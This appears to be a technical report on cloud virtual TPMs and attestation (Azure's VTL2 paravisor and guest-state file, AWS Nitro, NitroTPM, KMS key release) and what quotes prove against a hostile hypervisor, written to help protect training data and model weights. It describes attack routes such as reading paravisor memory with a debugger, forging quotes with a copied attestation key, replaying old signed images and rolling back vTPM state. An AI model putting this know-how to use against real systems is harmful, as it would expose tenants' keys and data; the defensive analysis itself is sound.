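Ordinary Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, runs a vTPM in a process on the host. *Windows VTL2 Technical Exploration* reports that Trusted Launch works differently. A security researcher created Trusted Launch machines on Azure Local, the version of Azure that customers run on their own servers, where an outsider can inspect the host. The usual vTPM process was missing from the host, but the guest still listed a TPM among its devices, and the TPM worked.

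The vTPM had moved into the virtual machine. Hyper-V can divide one virtual machine into virtual trust levels (VTLs), each with its own memory permissions. The hypervisor enforces these permissions, so a kernel at a lower level cannot change them even with full administrator rights. Microsoft's specification allows up to 16 levels, numbered from the least privileged. Trusted Launch uses them as follows:

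| Level | What runs there | What can read its memory on an ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| VTL0 | The guest operating system and the training job | The higher levels and the host |
| VTL1 | On Windows, a small secure kernel that protects credentials | VTL2 and the host |
| VTL2 | The paravisor, which contains the vTPM | The host |

A paravisor is a small privileged layer inside a virtual machine that provides devices to the operating system. Microsoft put its paravisor in VTL2 because Windows already used VTL1, according to *OpenHCL Architecture*, a page in the developers' guide to OpenVMM, Microsoft's open-source virtualisation project. To a tenant inside the guest, the paravisor shows up as about 50 MB of reserved memory.

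This arrangement does not fit well with Microsoft's statement, in its overview of Trusted Launch, that the vTPM runs outside the reach of any virtual machine. The vTPM's code and keys occupy memory that belongs to the tenant's virtual machine, but the guest operating system cannot reach them, which is what matters against an intruder in that operating system.

The researcher followed a single TPM command through the layers:

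1. A program in the guest asks for information about the TPM.
2. The guest's TPM driver reads from an address reserved for the device. No ordinary memory lies behind that address, so the processor stops the guest and passes control to the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor switches the virtual processor from VTL0 to VTL2.
4. The paravisor works out which device the guest wanted and passes the command to the vTPM code.

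The guest's driver behaves as it would with a physical chip, so the tenant can use an unmodified operating system.

### OpenHCL and its spread

Pulapaka writes that Microsoft introduced this layer for Trusted Launch and later extended it to Azure Boost and confidential VMs. Azure Boost is hardware that takes over network and storage work from the host. The vTPM's move into the virtual machine therefore came before Azure Boost.

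The researcher found a closed-source Microsoft program in VTL2, built as one large kernel. Its successor, OpenHCL, which Microsoft open-sourced in October 2024, consists of a minimal Linux kernel and programs written in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. *Announcing the open sourcing of OpenHCL* (Perezvargas, 2024) reported that new Azure Boost machine types used OpenHCL and that more than 1.5 million virtual machines had run with it in the previous month. A tenant on an older machine type may still have the closed-source version.

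The 1.5 million figure dates from 2024 and covers every use of OpenHCL, so it is not a count of vTPMs. The abstract for *OpenHCL*, a 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, describes OpenHCL's role in Azure at the time as translating between older guests and newer devices. A later Microsoft progress report on the wider OpenVMM project gives no newer number of machines.

Outsiders can look for flaws in the paravisor because its code is open, but a tenant on an ordinary virtual machine cannot verify which build is running. The host loads the paravisor into the machine's memory at startup, and the processor provides no measurement that the tenant could use to compare the loaded code with the published source.

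### What the move changes, and what the host can still read

Running the vTPM in VTL2 mainly helps contain flaws in the vTPM itself. A vTPM has to parse commands from the guest, and an attacker who controls the guest can send malformed ones. The researcher had found several vTPM vulnerabilities in earlier work. In the older design, an attacker who exploited such a flaw to run code would be running it in a process on the host, a good starting point for attacking the hypervisor or the other tenants. With the vTPM in VTL2, the code would run in a more privileged part of the virtual machine the attacker already occupies, and the attacker would need a second flaw to reach the host.

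This mostly protects Microsoft and the neighbours on the server, and it protects the tenant when a neighbour is the one under attack. It does much less for a tenant whose own guest sent the malformed command. An attacker who controlled VTL2 could read the vTPM's keys, sign false boot measurements, and watch the guest's memory from a level that the guest's security software cannot inspect. OpenHCL has some defences. It is written in Rust, which makes the initial flaw less likely, and it can run the vTPM in its own worker process, so that a bug in another device does not immediately expose the keys.

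The move does not keep the operator out. Pulapaka writes that each virtual machine gets its own paravisor and shares nothing with the host or with other machines. That is true of the running software, but the memory is still on the operator's server, and on an ordinary machine the hypervisor that enforces the trust levels also belongs to the operator. The researcher demonstrated this by attaching a debugger to the hypervisor, locating the paravisor in the server's physical memory, reading its working data and temporarily changing the code that executes TPM commands. They then restored the original code so the guest could keep running.

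The experiment used a server that the researcher controlled. Microsoft presumably restricts who can attach a debugger to a production host, but a tenant cannot verify those internal restrictions with a quote. Someone who can read VTL2 can copy the attestation key and then produce quotes that pass every check described above, including one by the tenant's own verifier. *OpenHCL Architecture* describes enforcing the boundary around VTL2 either in Hyper-V's software or in the processor. The processor option also encrypts the memory, but it is available only with a confidential VM.

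### The guest-state file

Azure stores the vTPM's keys, the Secure Boot lists and other security information in a file called VM Guest State (VMGS), which Microsoft describes as a storage object that Azure manages. VMGS is a small container of numbered files. According to OpenVMM's documentation, file 3 holds the vTPM's state. OpenVMM also publishes a tool that can read, create, change and remove these files while the machine is off.

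Who can read the file depends partly on whether it is encrypted, which the format supports but does not require. The guest's operating system cannot access the file directly and can only send commands to the vTPM. Azure manages the storage, so a tenant on an ordinary machine should assume that Microsoft can read the file. Encryption would help protect the keys in the file from someone who stole the stored copy, but not from the host, which can read them in the paravisor's memory once the machine starts.

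The operator also controls the Secure Boot lists. Anyone who can edit them could add a certificate that makes the guest's firmware accept a bootloader the tenant never approved. The vTPM would record the change in PCR 7, so a tenant that checks this register would notice, unless the same person had also tampered with the vTPM.

Legitimate updates reach the lists the same way. Microsoft's *Secure Boot update from 2011 to 2023 certificates* says that machines created after March 2024 typically already have the newer certificates, while long-running older ones do not. Microsoft manages the certificates in the virtual firmware, but on some machines an administrator has to start the update from inside the guest. Either way, the update affects keys sealed to PCR 7.

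Azure ties the guest-state file to the operating system disk and keeps it for as long as the disk exists. Snapshots appear to carry a copy, because Azure refuses to create a machine from a snapshot whose vTPM state is corrupt or locked. Software in the guest can corrupt or lock the state, and retrying with the same snapshot fails again. The tenant has to repair the vTPM on the original machine and take a new snapshot, so it is worth testing a restore before a long job depends on one.

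If the vTPM's state does travel with a snapshot on Azure, a key sealed on one machine might also open on a second machine restored from its snapshot, if both boot the same software. Google Cloud, by contrast, ties each vTPM to its original machine. Azure's approach would make recovery easier but weaken sealing as a defence against an administrator who can copy disks. A tenant can check this by sealing a test secret, creating a second machine from a snapshot and trying to open the secret there.

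Microsoft warns that on machines with ephemeral operating system disks, which do not keep their contents permanently, keys created or sealed after the machine's creation may disappear when Azure reinstalls the machine or moves it away from failing hardware. A training node that seals its only copy of a checkpoint key could therefore lose access to the checkpoints. Trusted Launch covers only the operating system and its disk, so datasets, checkpoints and programs on a separate data disk need their own encryption and integrity checks.

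## AWS NitroTPM: attestation signed by the hypervisor

AWS tells tenants that its staff have no way to access a running machine, which is a stronger promise than Google or Microsoft make for their ordinary virtual machines. If this is true, a tenant has good reason to believe a statement signed by the hypervisor, since no employee can log in and tamper with the software that signs it.

AWS calls this protection confidential computing and describes it as "always on". It uses the term more broadly than most of the industry, since tenants still have to trust the hypervisor. AWS also rents machines with AMD's memory encryption, but it promises this protection on every modern instance, its word for a virtual machine on its rental service, EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud).

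### A server without a login

The promise depends on the Nitro System, the hardware and software that AWS launched in 2017 and now uses under all modern EC2 instances. On a conventional virtualised server, the main processors run the tenants' machines and also the operator's storage, networking and management software. Administrators log in there when something breaks. AWS moved most of the operator's software onto separate computers inside the server. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the main parts:

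- Nitro Cards handle storage, networking and management. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control network.
- The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board. It blocks unauthorised changes to firmware and can hold the main processors in reset.
- The Nitro Hypervisor divides up memory and processors and assigns devices such as GPUs to instances. It has no shell, interactive login, networking stack or general-purpose file system.

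The server starts in this order:

1. The Nitro Controller starts from code built into its chip, then measures and verifies its own firmware with the help of a physical TPM. If the firmware has changed, the keys for the next stage stay locked and the server leaves service.
2. The Controller checks the main board's firmware while the Security Chip holds the main processors in reset.
3. The Security Chip releases the processors, which start on the firmware that the Controller has just checked.
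4. The Controller loads a signed copy of the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive.

This resembles Google's use of Titan. The Security Chip also lets AWS rent out bare-metal instances, because it stops a tenant's software from rewriting the firmware even without a hypervisor.

AWS staff maintain these servers through a limited set of administrative APIs. According to AWS, even operators with the highest privileges are restricted to these APIs, none of which can access customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS's statement that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to a GPU or machine-learning accelerator. The statement names the P4 and P5 GPU instances and AWS's own Trainium chips.

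This would protect a tenant against a rogue employee better than access rules and background checks do. An employee with a grudge, or a thief with an employee's password, would have no command for reading an instance's memory. The tenant also doesn't have to change any training code.

### What NCC Group reviewed

The main outside evidence comes from NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy that AWS hired to review the design in late 2022 and early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of NCC's report, assessed seven claims:

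1. No employee can log in to the host.
2. No administrative API can access customer content on the host.
3. No employee can access customer content on the server's local storage or on encrypted EBS volumes (EBS is AWS's network disk service).
4. No employee can access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs access to those APIs.
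7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on a host directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven. They describe short-lived access tokens that work only for particular resources, and quotas that limit how many servers one person can affect. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections. Such procedures are often the weak point in similar systems. They judged that a malicious operator could do about as much harm as a small hardware failure. That would interrupt a training job but not expose the model.

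The review was narrow, though. Redford and Kuan worked mainly from interviews with Nitro engineers and documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine the implementation of any component in depth. They also left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and physical security. They write that they cannot vouch that the implementation matches the design.

AWS usually describes the review without these limits. Liguori wrote in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC had "affirmed our claims". Wilson's (2026) conference slides, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, list the review as independent validation, although they call it an architecture review. A tenant should read both as statements about a design.

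A design review also cannot show which code is running today. AWS can replace the entire hypervisor while instances keep running, and tenants barely notice. This lets AWS fix security flaws without waiting for anyone to restart. But a two-month training job could run on several hypervisor versions without the tenant knowing, and none of them may be the version whose design NCC reviewed more than three years ago.

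Redford and Kuan also give no assurance about later policy changes, whether voluntary or forced. This matters to a tenant worried that a state might compel the operator. The seventh claim limits what an individual employee can do, but AWS as a company can still write, sign and deploy a new hypervisor through the authorised service. A government would presumably order AWS to use that route.

*Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), an academic survey, covers Nitro Enclaves, a related product that creates a small isolated machine from part of an instance's own memory and processors. The survey found it unclear what part the dedicated Nitro hardware plays in protecting an enclave. It cites AWS's claim that the hypervisor and memory controller enforce the isolation.

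### The contract and the proof

AWS has also put the promise into its Service Terms, which state that there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read, copy or modify customer content on a Nitro instance. AWS (2023) announced the clause alongside the NCC report, and the May 2026 version of the terms still contains it.

A contract gives the tenant grounds for a claim if the promise turns out to be false, but it doesn't help the tenant find out. Under the same terms, EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. The promise also covers only instances and the encrypted EBS volumes attached to them. It does not mention unencrypted volumes or object storage, where many training jobs keep their checkpoints. A tenant can protect checkpoints stored there by encrypting them before they leave the instance.

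The newest evidence is a set of mathematical proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that AWS announced in December 2025. It sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that map each guest's memory to physical memory. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it and cannot reach a guest's memory directly. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports that AWS proved properties of this component in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof, including that a guest's private data can leak only through permitted channels and that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of the others unchanged. The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines then, and Wilson's slides list 330,000 lines of proof for 2026.

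This is much stronger evidence than a design review because it concerns the code that enforces isolation. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* reports that the proofs are limited to the calls that create, run and remove a virtual machine, and that they assume the compiler and hardware work correctly. AWS offers the component only on instances with Graviton5, its own Arm processor, so it isn't available to tenants training on P4 or P5 machines, which use Intel or AMD processors.

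Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. A tenant would still need a way to confirm that its own server runs the proven code, and the document that AWS signs for tenants contains no measurement of the hypervisor.

### From NitroTPM to instance attestation

AWS added evidence for tenants in stages, starting with NitroTPM, a vTPM that follows the TPM 2.0 standard and became available in 2022. Chandrashekar writes in *Deep dive into NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot support in Amazon EC2* that NitroTPM derives its root of trust from the Nitro Security Chip, and that AWS sets up the vTPM's endorsement key when creating the instance. Tenants can seal disk keys to NitroTPM in the usual way.

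In May 2024, AWS (2024) introduced an API that returns the public half of an instance's endorsement key, at no extra charge and in every commercial region outside China. A verifier can use it to confirm that an attestation key belongs to a particular instance, through a standard TPM 2.0 procedure:

1. The instance sends the verifier the public half of its attestation key.
2. The verifier fetches the endorsement key from AWS. It uses that key to encrypt a random secret, which it ties to a hash of the attestation key.
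3. The NitroTPM decrypts the secret only if it holds that attestation key.
4. The instance sends the secret back, and the verifier can then accept quotes signed with the attestation key.

EC2 instance attestation, which became generally available in September 2025, eliminates this exchange. The instance obtains one signed document that a verifier can check against AWS's root certificate. Attestation also works on instances with GPUs and AI chips. AWS (2025) explains that customers could already configure an instance to lock out their own administrators, but could not verify that a given instance had that configuration.

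### An image that one hash can describe

AWS extends the boot measurement to training code and libraries by changing how the tenant builds the disk image, or Amazon Machine Image (AMI). In the resulting attestable AMI, a chain of hashes connects the boot measurement to every file in the system.

The tenant builds one with Amazon Linux 2023 and KIWI NG, an open-source tool for making Linux images. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes the ingredients, which fit together as follows:

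1. The tenant lists the operating system, packages, kernel settings and its own programs in a description file.
2. KIWI NG packs the root file system into erofs, a read-only format.
3. A Linux feature called dm-verity hashes the blocks of that file system and combines the results into a single root hash. The build places this hash in the kernel command line, the text options that the kernel reads when it starts.
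4. The build combines the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the command line into one boot binary, a unified kernel image.
5. A utility named `nitro-tpm-pcr-compute` calculates the PCR values that this binary should produce when it boots. These are the reference values.

In symbols:

```
r = root hash of all the file system's blocks
C = kernel command line, which contains r
U = boot binary, which contains the kernel, the ramdisk and C
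PCR 4 depends on H(U)
```

Suppose an attacker changes one line of a training script in the image. If the attacker rebuilds the image properly, r changes, which changes C, U and finally PCR 4. If the attacker keeps the old r so that PCR 4 stays the same, the altered block no longer matches r, and the kernel will not read the block. The attack fails in both cases, even though the firmware hashed only one file.

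This closes two gaps in Google's automatic check. The ramdisk is inside the boot binary, so PCR 4 covers it. The reference values also come from the build rather than the first boot, so an image altered after the build fails the check as soon as it starts.

This makes the instance less convenient for the tenant. The instance keeps any changes to folders such as `/etc` and `/var` in memory and loses them when it restarts. AWS requires this because a lasting change would alter the measurements and make the instance fail attestation after a restart. Checkpoints therefore need a separate volume or remote storage. Upgrading one library properly means building a new image with new reference values, which may annoy researchers who are used to installing packages as they go.

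The root hash covers only what is in the image. If the job downloads its training script from a code repository after booting, the attestation does not cover that script unless a program in the image checks the script's hash first. The same is true of datasets and containers.

A matching hash also doesn't mean that the image is safe. An image with a weak password on an open login will still match its own reference values. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* makes the customer responsible for configuring the image. AWS provides a sample for an "isolated compute environment", which gives administrators and users no interactive access and no way to reach the data that the instance is processing. A company that trains on licensed data could use such an image to show the data's owner that the company's staff cannot copy the dataset from the instance. The owner would want to inspect the image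 description before accepting the hash.

### What the attestation document contains

The NitroTPM generates the attestation document, but the Nitro Hypervisor signs it, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. The fields below come from AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, a guide for tenants who want to build their own verifier.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `module_id` | Identifier of the hypervisor module that issued the document |
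| `timestamp` | Time of creation, in milliseconds |
| `digest` | Hash function behind the register values, SHA-384 |
| `nitrotpm_pcrs` | The PCR values at that moment |
| `certificate` | Certificate for the key that signed the document |
| `cabundle` | The certificates above it, starting with AWS's root |
| `public_key` (optional) | A key that the recipient can use to encrypt its reply |
| `user_data` (optional) | Up to 1,024 bytes of the tenant's choice |
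| `nonce` (optional) | A fresh number from the verifier |

There is no event log. The verifier doesn't need one if it already has the reference values from the build, but without a log it is harder to find out why a machine failed.

The document uses a compact binary format called CBOR and carries an elliptic-curve signature. A verifier would check it like this:

1. Decode the outer structure and extract the document.
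2. Arrange the certificates into a chain from the signing certificate up to the root, and check that each one is within its dates. AWS lists the root first, so some software libraries need the order reversed.
3. Confirm that the root is the one AWS publishes, using a copy or fingerprint obtained beforehand.
4. Verify the signature on the document.
5. Check the nonce, then compare the PCR values with the reference values.

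AWS's list of validation steps ends with checking the signature. A developer who followed only that list would accept a genuine document from an instance running any software, so the developer also needs to compare the measurements in the document with the expected values.

The root certificate is valid for 30 years and is named after Nitro Enclaves. AWS instructs users to disable revocation list checks, so if AWS revoked an intermediate certificate, a tenant's verifier would not detect this in the usual way.

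No field in the attestation document identifies the AWS account that owns the instance. Someone could copy the tenant's image into another account, boot it there and get a document with the same PCR 4. This matters if the image takes settings from outside, such as the storage location for its checkpoints, because the copy could send the checkpoints somewhere else. A tenant with its own verifier should therefore also check which account owns the instance.

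The verifier trusts the hypervisor for all of this, and whoever controlled it could presumably have it sign false values. Independent guidance tends to focus on other attackers. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), for example, uses a threat model in which attacks on an enclave come from the customer's own parent instance.

### Constant firmware registers and the three that count

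On AWS, the firmware registers PCR 0 and PCR 1 hold constant values. AWS controls the early boot code and wants to update it without breaking customers' policies, so it keeps changes in that code out of these registers.

A firmware update can therefore never lock a tenant out of its own keys, but the tenant gets no evidence about the firmware. Even Google's PCR 0 reveals more. Two AWS instances with entirely different firmware would report the same values, yet the tenant relies on that firmware for the measurement in PCR 4. Still, a tenant who already trusts the hypervisor takes on little extra risk by trusting firmware from the same company.

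Three other registers identify an attestable image:

- PCR 4 covers every binary that the UEFI firmware runs. For an attestable image that means the unified boot binary, and through it the whole file system.
- PCR 12 covers any command line passed to the boot binary from outside.
- PCR 7 covers the Secure Boot policy, including the certificates that the firmware accepts.

PCR 12 is included because someone could boot the genuine binary with different options, such as ones that point the kernel at another disk or turn off the dm-verity check. PCR 4 would still match because the binary itself had not changed. In AWS's sample policy, the expected PCR 12 value is all zeros, which means that nobody passed the binary a separate command line.

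### How KMS releases a key

The tenant doesn't have to build a verifier. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) stores encryption keys and can check attestation documents itself. A tenant that wanted to protect a dataset would set it up roughly like this:

1. The tenant encrypts the dataset with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a key held in KMS.
2. It writes a policy for the KMS key. The policy names the role (an AWS identity with its own permissions) that the training instance will use, the operations allowed, and the required PCR values.
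3. The instance boots from the attestable image and creates a fresh pair of keys. It requests an attestation document that includes the public half.
4. The instance sends KMS the encrypted data key and the document, using the credentials of its role.
5. KMS validates the document and compares its PCR values with the policy. If they differ, KMS refuses.
6. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts the result with the public key from the document.
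7. The instance opens the reply with its private key and decrypts the dataset.

Step 6 protects against stolen credentials. If a thief copies the role's credentials and a recent attestation document to a laptop, KMS may accept the request, but the thief cannot decrypt the response because only the instance has the private key. Replacing the public key in the document would invalidate the hypervisor's signature. The encryption also protects the data key from anyone who intercepts the response.

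Attestation doesn't protect against an intruder who takes over the instance after it has booted. The registers still show a clean boot, so an intruder with administrator rights could request a new attestation document containing their own public key, and KMS would respond. The isolated image helps by removing interactive access. In principle, a tenant could also have the image extend PCR 12 with an arbitrary value after fetching its keys. Later requests from that boot would then fail a policy that requires PCR 12 to be all zeros. This wouldn't stop the intruder from reading the data key from memory, but it would protect other secrets that the same policy covers.

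The policy also needs protection, because an administrator who can edit it could add the PCR values of a different image or remove the condition. A company should not give the people who launch training instances permission to edit the policy, for much the same reason that a Google customer should separate the right to update a baseline.

With KMS, AWS supplies both the hypervisor that signs the attestation document and the service that verifies it. A tenant who wants the document verified independently can use a key service outside AWS, but then has to build the validation described above. The outside service still depends on the AWS hypervisor's signature.

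### Pinning one image or one certificate

The tenant must also choose which registers the policy checks. AWS recommends PCR 4 with PCR 12 for a standard boot, or PCR 7 for an instance that uses Secure Boot.

To use PCR 7, the tenant creates its own signing certificate, signs the boot binary with it, and installs it as the only certificate permitted in the image's UEFI settings. The firmware will then refuse to run anything the tenant hasn't signed, and PCR 7 shows that this rule was in force.

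| | PCR 4 and PCR 12 | PCR 7 |
|---|---|---|
| What passes | One exact image, with no outside command line | Any image signed under the tenant's certificate |
| After an update | The tenant adds the new values to the policy | The policy stays the same |
| Old images | Fail once the tenant removes their values | Pass until the tenant replaces the certificate |
| What the tenant must guard | The right to edit the policy | The right to edit the policy, and the signing key |

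A PCR 7 policy is easier to maintain because it can stay valid through many updates, but it also accepts old images with flaws that newer ones fix. Suppose the tenant's March image contains a flaw that lets an attacker in over the network. The tenant fixes it in April and signs the new image with the same certificate. An insider who can launch instances with the right role starts the March image. Its PCR 7 is identical, so KMS releases the key, and the insider uses the old flaw to get in and copy the key.

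To block the March image, the tenant has to create a new certificate, put it in the policy and rebuild its current images. AWS's documentation warns about this. A team that replaced its certificate after every security fix would lose most of the convenience that made PCR 7 attractive.

If the policy checks PCR 4 and PCR 12, the tenant blocks the March image by deleting its value from the policy. During a changeover, the policy can list both the old and new values, so that running jobs can still renew their keys while new jobs start on the new image. The build already computes the values, so a script can add them automatically, but that script needs careful protection because it can control what receives the key.

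PCR 4 and PCR 12 seem the better choice for model weights and checkpoints, because a large training job usually runs on a few fixed images and a thief needs only one vulnerable old image. PCR 7 makes more sense for less sensitive secrets on machines whose images change every few days.

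## What attestation proves when the hypervisor is hostile

Any register values a tenant's policy checks come from a vTPM on the operator's server. Researchers in confidential computing, which tries to protect programs from the owner of the computer they run on, see this as a serious weakness. In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023) write that a tenant who uses a vTPM on the host has to trust the provider, which defeats the purpose of confidential computing. They assume an attacker with physical access to the server and full control of its firmware, hypervisor and host operating system. Few tenants face an attacker that powerful, but assuming one makes it easier to see what a quote depends on.

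### From three premises to a false quote

The argument starts from three facts about ordinary virtual machines:

1. The hypervisor can reach the vTPM's keys and registers. On Google Cloud they sit unencrypted in the host's memory, and on Azure the host can read the paravisor that contains them. On AWS the hypervisor itself signs the attestation document.
2. The operator supplies the guest firmware, which takes the first measurement.
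3. The operator certifies the vTPM's keys.

A verifier normally accepts a quote if it passes four checks:

```
Quote:      Q = Sign(ak, PCRs || nonce)

Accept if:  the operator vouches for the key ak
            the signature on Q is valid
            the nonce is the one the verifier sent
            the PCRs equal the reference values
```

If someone who controls the hypervisor copies *ak*, the private attestation key, they can put the reference values into a quote, add the verifier's nonce and sign the result, and all four checks will pass. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger receives it before signing. Neither does the extend rule, which restricts only software that has to go through the vTPM's commands. A hostile hypervisor can read the reference values from any machine that booted the approved image.

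A hostile hypervisor may not need the vTPM's signing key to forge an attestation. Narayanan and colleagues point out that commands and replies usually travel between the guest and its vTPM through the hypervisor, which can alter them. It could replace the hash of a malicious bootloader with the hash of the approved one, and an uncompromised vTPM would then sign a false record.

The failure of either of the other two premises would also be enough to defeat attestation. A hostile operator could write firmware that measures the approved bootloader and then runs a different one, or could certify a key that has never been inside a vTPM. A repair therefore has to address all three premises. Moving the keys somewhere safer, for example, would not stop the firmware from running a bootloader it didn't measure.

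A true quote can also mislead a tenant. Suppose the guest boots the approved image, the vTPM records this correctly, and the key server releases the dataset key. The hypervisor can then copy that key from the guest's memory or change the training code there. The vTPM's registers stay the same because neither action is measured. Even a perfectly secure vTPM would not prevent this, since the guest's memory is unprotected.

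The vTPM's saved state is also exposed. According to Narayanan and colleagues, keeping that state across restarts usually requires a central management system, which the provider runs and the tenant must trust. Someone who copies the state can start a second vTPM with the same identity. If it receives the same measurements, it will open any secret the tenant sealed to the original.

Someone who restores an older copy of a virtual TPM's state can undo changes that the tenant relied on. For example, a TPM counts wrong passwords and blocks further guesses after too many, but restoring a saved copy resets the count. A training job might also use a TPM counter to check that it is resuming from its latest checkpoint rather than an older one that someone has substituted, but restoring an older copy would roll back that counter too.

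A quote from an ordinary virtual machine is therefore the operator's own statement about the guest. Clouds already sign simpler statements, such as instance identity documents, which list details like a machine's identifier, image and region. A quote contains much more detail, including changes inside the guest that the operator's control software would not otherwise detect. But the operator signs both, so a tenant who relies on either is trusting the operator to be truthful.

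Some customers can't rely on the operator's assurances. Eisoldt and colleagues cite gematik, a German certification body that requires confidential computing for electronic patient records. It also requires "provider exclusion", meaning technical barriers must prevent the infrastructure provider from accessing the cryptographic keys. An ordinary vTPM could not satisfy this requirement, however carefully the tenant checked its quotes.

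### The six adversaries

The table below applies if the tenant runs its own verifier, and that verifier performs all four checks and takes its reference values from the tenant's build.

| Adversary | What a valid quote proves | What the adversary could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder inside the guest | The measured boot files were unaltered at the last start | Work through programs that start later, or through a flaw in the approved kernel |
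| Tenant's own administrator | The machine booted an approved image, provided the administrator cannot edit the policy | Misuse legitimate access after the boot |
| Another tenant | This guest booted properly; nothing about the neighbour | Read memory through a flaw in the processor or hypervisor |
| Outsider who controls the hypervisor | Nothing dependable | Read secrets, change memory, forge quotes |
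| Operator employee | The guest booted properly, if the employee cannot reach the host's memory, the firmware or the signing keys | The same as the outsider, if the employee can reach them |
| State that compels the operator | Nothing dependable | Order the operator to do any of the above |

Quotes work best against an intruder inside the guest, because the hypervisor keeps the intruder away from the vTPM's keys. A quote taken after the next boot will show that the kernel was replaced, but it won't show a poisoned Python package that leaves the boot files unchanged.

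A quote protects against an administrator only if a colleague controls the key server and its policy. The administrator can then start a machine from an altered image but can't get keys for it.

A neighbouring tenant who only reads memory doesn't change the guest's vTPM registers, so the quote stays valid. A neighbour who also takes over the hypervisor is covered by the next row, as an outsider. A previous tenant of the same bare-metal node may have altered its firmware. The vTPM doesn't measure that firmware, so only evidence from the physical machine could reveal the change.

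An outside attacker may have only partial control of the hypervisor. An attacker who can only crash the host cannot forge a quote, but one who can only read the host's memory may be able to copy the attestation key and use it to forge quotes. The tenant can't tell from a quote how much access the attacker gained, so it seems safest to assume that attestation proves nothing dependable.

Whether measured boot exposes a malicious employee of the cloud operator depends on what that employee can access. It would expose a storage technician who swapped a boot disk but had no access to running hosts, but not an engineer who put a modified hypervisor into production. The operator's internal controls, such as AWS's design without staff logins, determine how many employees could do the latter. Tenants learn about those controls from documents and audits, because attestation quotes contain no information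 about them.

A state can get past controls that require two employees to agree by compelling the company that employs both. If it wanted a model's weights, it would probably order a copy of the stored checkpoints or the machine's memory rather than a false quote. The table entry is the same in either case.

### The missing link to the host's TPM

Berger and colleagues at IBM saw part of this problem when they virtualised the TPM in 2006. A PC maker can certify that a physical TPM is a real chip firmly attached to a particular motherboard, but a vTPM is a program that can move to another server with its virtual machine. The team therefore required a strong tie between each vTPM and the software and hardware beneath it. They also wanted outsiders to be able to distinguish a vTPM from a physical TPM. A remote verifier could then trace the chain of trust from the host's physical TPM, through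 the vTPM, into the guest.

They proposed four ways to certify a vTPM's keys. In one, the host's physical TPM certifies the vTPM's endorsement key. It does this with an ordinary quote, except that a hash of the new certificate's contents takes the place of the nonce:

```
c       = H(contents of the certificate for the vTPM's endorsement key)
Q_host  = Sign(ak_host, PCRs_host || c)
```

Here *ak_host* and *PCRs_host* belong to the physical TPM. The signature ties the vTPM's identity to the record of how the host and its hypervisor booted. An outside certificate authority can then certify the vTPM's attestation keys through the usual procedure.

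In one variant, the physical TPM's attestation key certifies the vTPM's attestation keys directly, without an endorsement key, so new keys are quick to certify. A simpler design omits the physical TPM, and a local certificate authority certifies the endorsement key instead. The vTPMs could also run in a secure coprocessor, a tamper-resistant computer on a card, with a certificate from the card's manufacturer. This last design is presumably why Berger and colleagues wrote that a software TPM can be as secure as a hardware one.

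They compared the three designs that don't need a special card:

| Who certifies what | Link to the host | How the guest gets a certificate | After a move to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's TPM certifies the endorsement key | Yes | Usual procedure | Replace the endorsement key and the attestation keys |
| The host's TPM certifies the attestation keys | Yes | New procedure, so guest software must change | Replace the attestation keys |
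| A local authority certifies the endorsement key | No | Usual procedure | Nothing to replace |

Most of the problems arise when the virtual machine moves to another host. If the certificate names the old host, it becomes wrong as soon as the guest resumes on the new one. Programs inside the guest may still hold the old keys and would all have to replace them. A client that checks the certificate during the move might go on trusting a machine that now runs on a different host. Berger and colleagues suggested a service that would notify interested parties of each move, but they had not built one. They also thought the evidence should include a history of every host the machine had run on, but had not found an efficient way to provide it.

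Today's cloud operators act as something close to a local certificate authority for their vTPMs. Google gives tenants no measurement from the Titan chip, Microsoft's certificate chain ends at its own certificate authority, and AWS's attestation document contains no measurement of the hypervisor. So tenants on ordinary virtual machines get no evidence about the host that they could check against a physical chip. They can still tell a vTPM from a physical TPM, because the operator issues the vTPM's certificates instead of a chip maker.

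Live migration explains this choice for general-purpose machines but is a weaker reason for training machines, because clouds generally stop GPU machines for maintenance instead of moving them while they run. An operator could issue a certificate tied to the host each time a machine starts, and it would usually stay correct until the machine stopped.

The tenant would also need to know what the host's measurements mean. A hash of the hypervisor is of little use unless the operator publishes reference values, and preferably the source code too. AWS can replace its hypervisor while guests keep running, so a record of the host's boot could go out of date within days. Even without source code, publishing the hash of every hypervisor build would make it harder for an operator to give one tenant a special build unnoticed.

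### The providers' replies

The providers' own documents and contracts suggest three replies to this objection.

One reply is that an operator who can read the guest's memory doesn't need to forge anything. Zimmerman came close to this reply when she compared Google's vTPM with the guest's memory, since both are unencrypted, though she conceded that the risk increases.

For a single running job, unforgeable quotes would add little protection, because a hostile operator can already take the weights from ordinary memory. They matter more for secrets that are not in memory yet. Suppose a company's key server holds the keys to ten encrypted datasets and releases each key only to a machine with a valid quote. Someone who can read one training machine's memory gets the dataset that machine is using. With a copied attestation key, the same person could also request the keys to the other nine, if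 the policy allows that machine to have them.

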